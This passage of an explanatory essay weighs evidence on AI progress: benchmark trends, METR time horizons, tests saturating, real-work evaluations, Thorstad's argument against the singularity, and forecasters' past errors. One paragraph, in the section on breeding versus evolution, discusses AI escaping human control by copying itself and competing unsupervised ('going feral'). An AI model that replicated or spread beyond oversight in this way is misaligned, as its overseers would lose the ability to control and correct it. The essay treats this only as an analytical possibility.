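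Progress could also come from spending more on each model. Comparing models of similar size partly checks for this, because size largely determines the cost of producing each word. Among models with around 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), scores rose from 107 for LLaMA-33B in early 2023 to 131 for Gemma 3 27B in March 2025 and 142 for Gemma 4 31B in April 2026. Elliot Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology.

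These comparisons aren't perfect, because newer models often write much more text before they answer. The AI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in *AI #172*, recommends that companies always publish scores alongside the tokens (pieces of text), money or time that a model used. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from using more of these resources.

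On some tests, the best models are still far ahead of typical ones. *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of them and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 models completed less than 20 percent. These results resemble Gould's picture of life, in that most models are near the lower limit and a few are far above it. But the other models may catch up. On cybersecurity tests, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best model that anyone can download only six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

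### Who chooses the tests

Charts of AI progress don't rely on hindsight as milestone charts do, but people still pick the tests, and they retire a test once models have nearly solved it. A new test is useful if today's models mostly fail it and next year's might pass it, so almost any current chart will start low and climb.

Hard tests can now become too easy to be useful within months. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest level of the FrontierMath mathematics test in early 2026, and Fable 5 then scored 88 percent. METR had a similar problem, warning in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its old set of tasks, and has since added longer ones. METR wrote in the full title of its November update that abilities "are getting harder to measure".

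Measured progress also depends on which fields are tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) deliberately test the fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and leave out government and real estate. That is sensible for a company deciding which model to buy, but it would exaggerate AI's effect on the whole economy. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these fields partly because computers can check the answers automatically.

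A single index can hide such differences. When GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, it scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

AI ability also has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can't tell whether AI is improving exponentially unless one more point on a measure always means the same amount of improvement, and that no existing measure works this way. For example, since 2024 Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially. We can be confident that newer models are better, but much less confident about whether the improvement is linear or exponential.

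Tests based on real work show slower progress. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two scored 65 percent on average. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

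*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Benchmark-based estimates of the task length at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. That would be a short delay if both improved at the same rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure is growing much more slowly.

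### Breeding instead of evolution

AI progress looks like a driven trend, because most AI lineages are changing in the same direction. They are doing so because developers are trying to make AI more capable and customers pay them for it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine* why this differs from what happens in nature.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, developers copy some more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. But a process can meet these conditions and still be only slightly Darwinian. Organisms mostly change in small, undirected steps and inherit their features from a few parents, whereas AI developers can redesign a system from scratch or borrow an idea from a rival. Developers also predict which changes will help and then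 choose which systems to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think this choice matters most.

Some writers compare AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not descend from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs obedient and a few aggressive, so the direction of change depends on what breeders want.

Even if natural selection did push most animals toward intelligence, that would give us no reason to expect AI developers to keep pushing in the same direction, just as a trend among wild wolves wouldn't tell us what dog breeders will want next. Fast AI progress is also no evidence that evolution tends toward intelligence. Boudry and Friederich note that Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world. They think many such predictions relied on the mistaken belief that natural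 selection drives life toward perfection.

A defender of the inherent-drive argument might reply that AI could escape human control, a possibility Boudry and Friederich take seriously. If AI systems copied themselves and competed without supervision, they would "go feral", and blind natural selection could begin to act on them in dangerous ways. But selection would favour programs that are good at spreading, and a small program that needs little computing power might spread better than a very intelligent one. If AI systems instead planned their own improvement, Boudry and Friederich point out, the process would still not be blind, because its direction would depend on what those systems were trying to achieve.

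A driven trend can stop when its cause weakens, as may have happened with human brains. In AI, investors could lose confidence or governments could impose limits, and companies sometimes choose to wait, as they did in the pauses of 2026.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a stronger claim than that AI will continue to progress. Thorstad argues that it requires fast growth sustained for a very long time. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth now isn't enough, since world population also grew rapidly before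 it slowed.

His main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars they spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. Regularly doubling the capacity of computer hardware also took far more research over time. The progress each researcher produced fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

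The usual reply is that AI could do the extra research itself. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, and each doubling doubles the research done per year. How long later doublings take then depends on how much more research each one needs than the one before.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
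| 1.5 times as much | 3.1 years | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 5 years | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 13 years | 113 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase. Progress accelerates in the top row, but it slows down in the bottom row even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

Thorstad's own hardware example is compatible with accelerating AI progress. Between 1971 and 2014, hardware capacity doubled about every two years, for a total of more than 21 doublings. The research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over that period, which is only about 14 percent per doubling. If AI research gets harder at a similar rate, progress would accelerate as long as each doubling of AI ability increased the research done per year by more than 14 percent.

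Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that acceleration will last. AI research may get harder much faster than chip research did, and researchers, however clever, also need computing power and time to run experiments. But his objection weakens forecasts of transformative AI much less, because transformative AI might need only a few more years of steady progress.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

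The evidence from AI companies is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

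Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

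Both Google DeepMind statements could be true. If research problems became twice as hard while AI doubled what each researcher could do, progress would continue at the same rate. AI would then be a major cause of the gains, even though they came no faster than before. The October report is better evidence about speed because it is based on measurements rather than a general remark. But it covers only one company, and a steady rise on its index need not mean that ability is rising steadily.

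### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Todd had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94 percent by September.

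Cotra, whose biological forecast also proved too slow, similarly underestimated progress in January 2026, when she predicted that the longest METR horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Only weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this already felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the horizon of a working week that METR reported in November is well above her prediction.

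These errors are a good reason to take fast progress seriously, but they aren't fully independent. The success of reasoning models could have made many forecasts too low at once, and the next surprise could be slower progress than forecast. Eighteen months is also a short period for judging forecasts that run for decades.

Long-range forecasts are much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This milestone is demanding because a single occupation can delay it, and AI could transform society well before then. Given Todd's results, these dates may well be too late.

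### Continued progress, transformative AI and superintelligence

The evidence for continued progress over the next year or two is strong. Many companies' models are improving on several measures, and METR has seen no sign that its exponential trend is slowing. This doesn't rule out a later slowdown along an S-shaped curve, and METR warns that small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

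Differences in the growth rate also lead to very different horizons within a few years. If a 40-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 41,000 hours in three years, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025, it reaches about 1,400 hours, or a little over eight months of full-time work.

Transformative AI requires more than long horizons on software tasks, because much valuable work has no answer that a computer can check. METR's November tests included some of this work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best where success is quick and easy to check, so judgement may keep improving more slowly than programming.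 Still, AI could transform society without being good at everything. Models already do about two thirds of what Epoch AI asks of its staff, which makes such a transformation fairly likely in the coming decades if investment continues.

The case for superintelligence is weaker because most tests stop at or near the human level. A model can't score above 100 percent, and METR can't time people on tasks that no person can do. Mathematics is an exception, since AI has proved open conjectures. But a superintelligence would also have to excel at kinds of judgement in which AI still does worse than ordinary professionals. To forecast superintelligence from today's scores, we have to assume that progress will spread to those kinds of judgement and continue well past the level at which people can easily grade the results.
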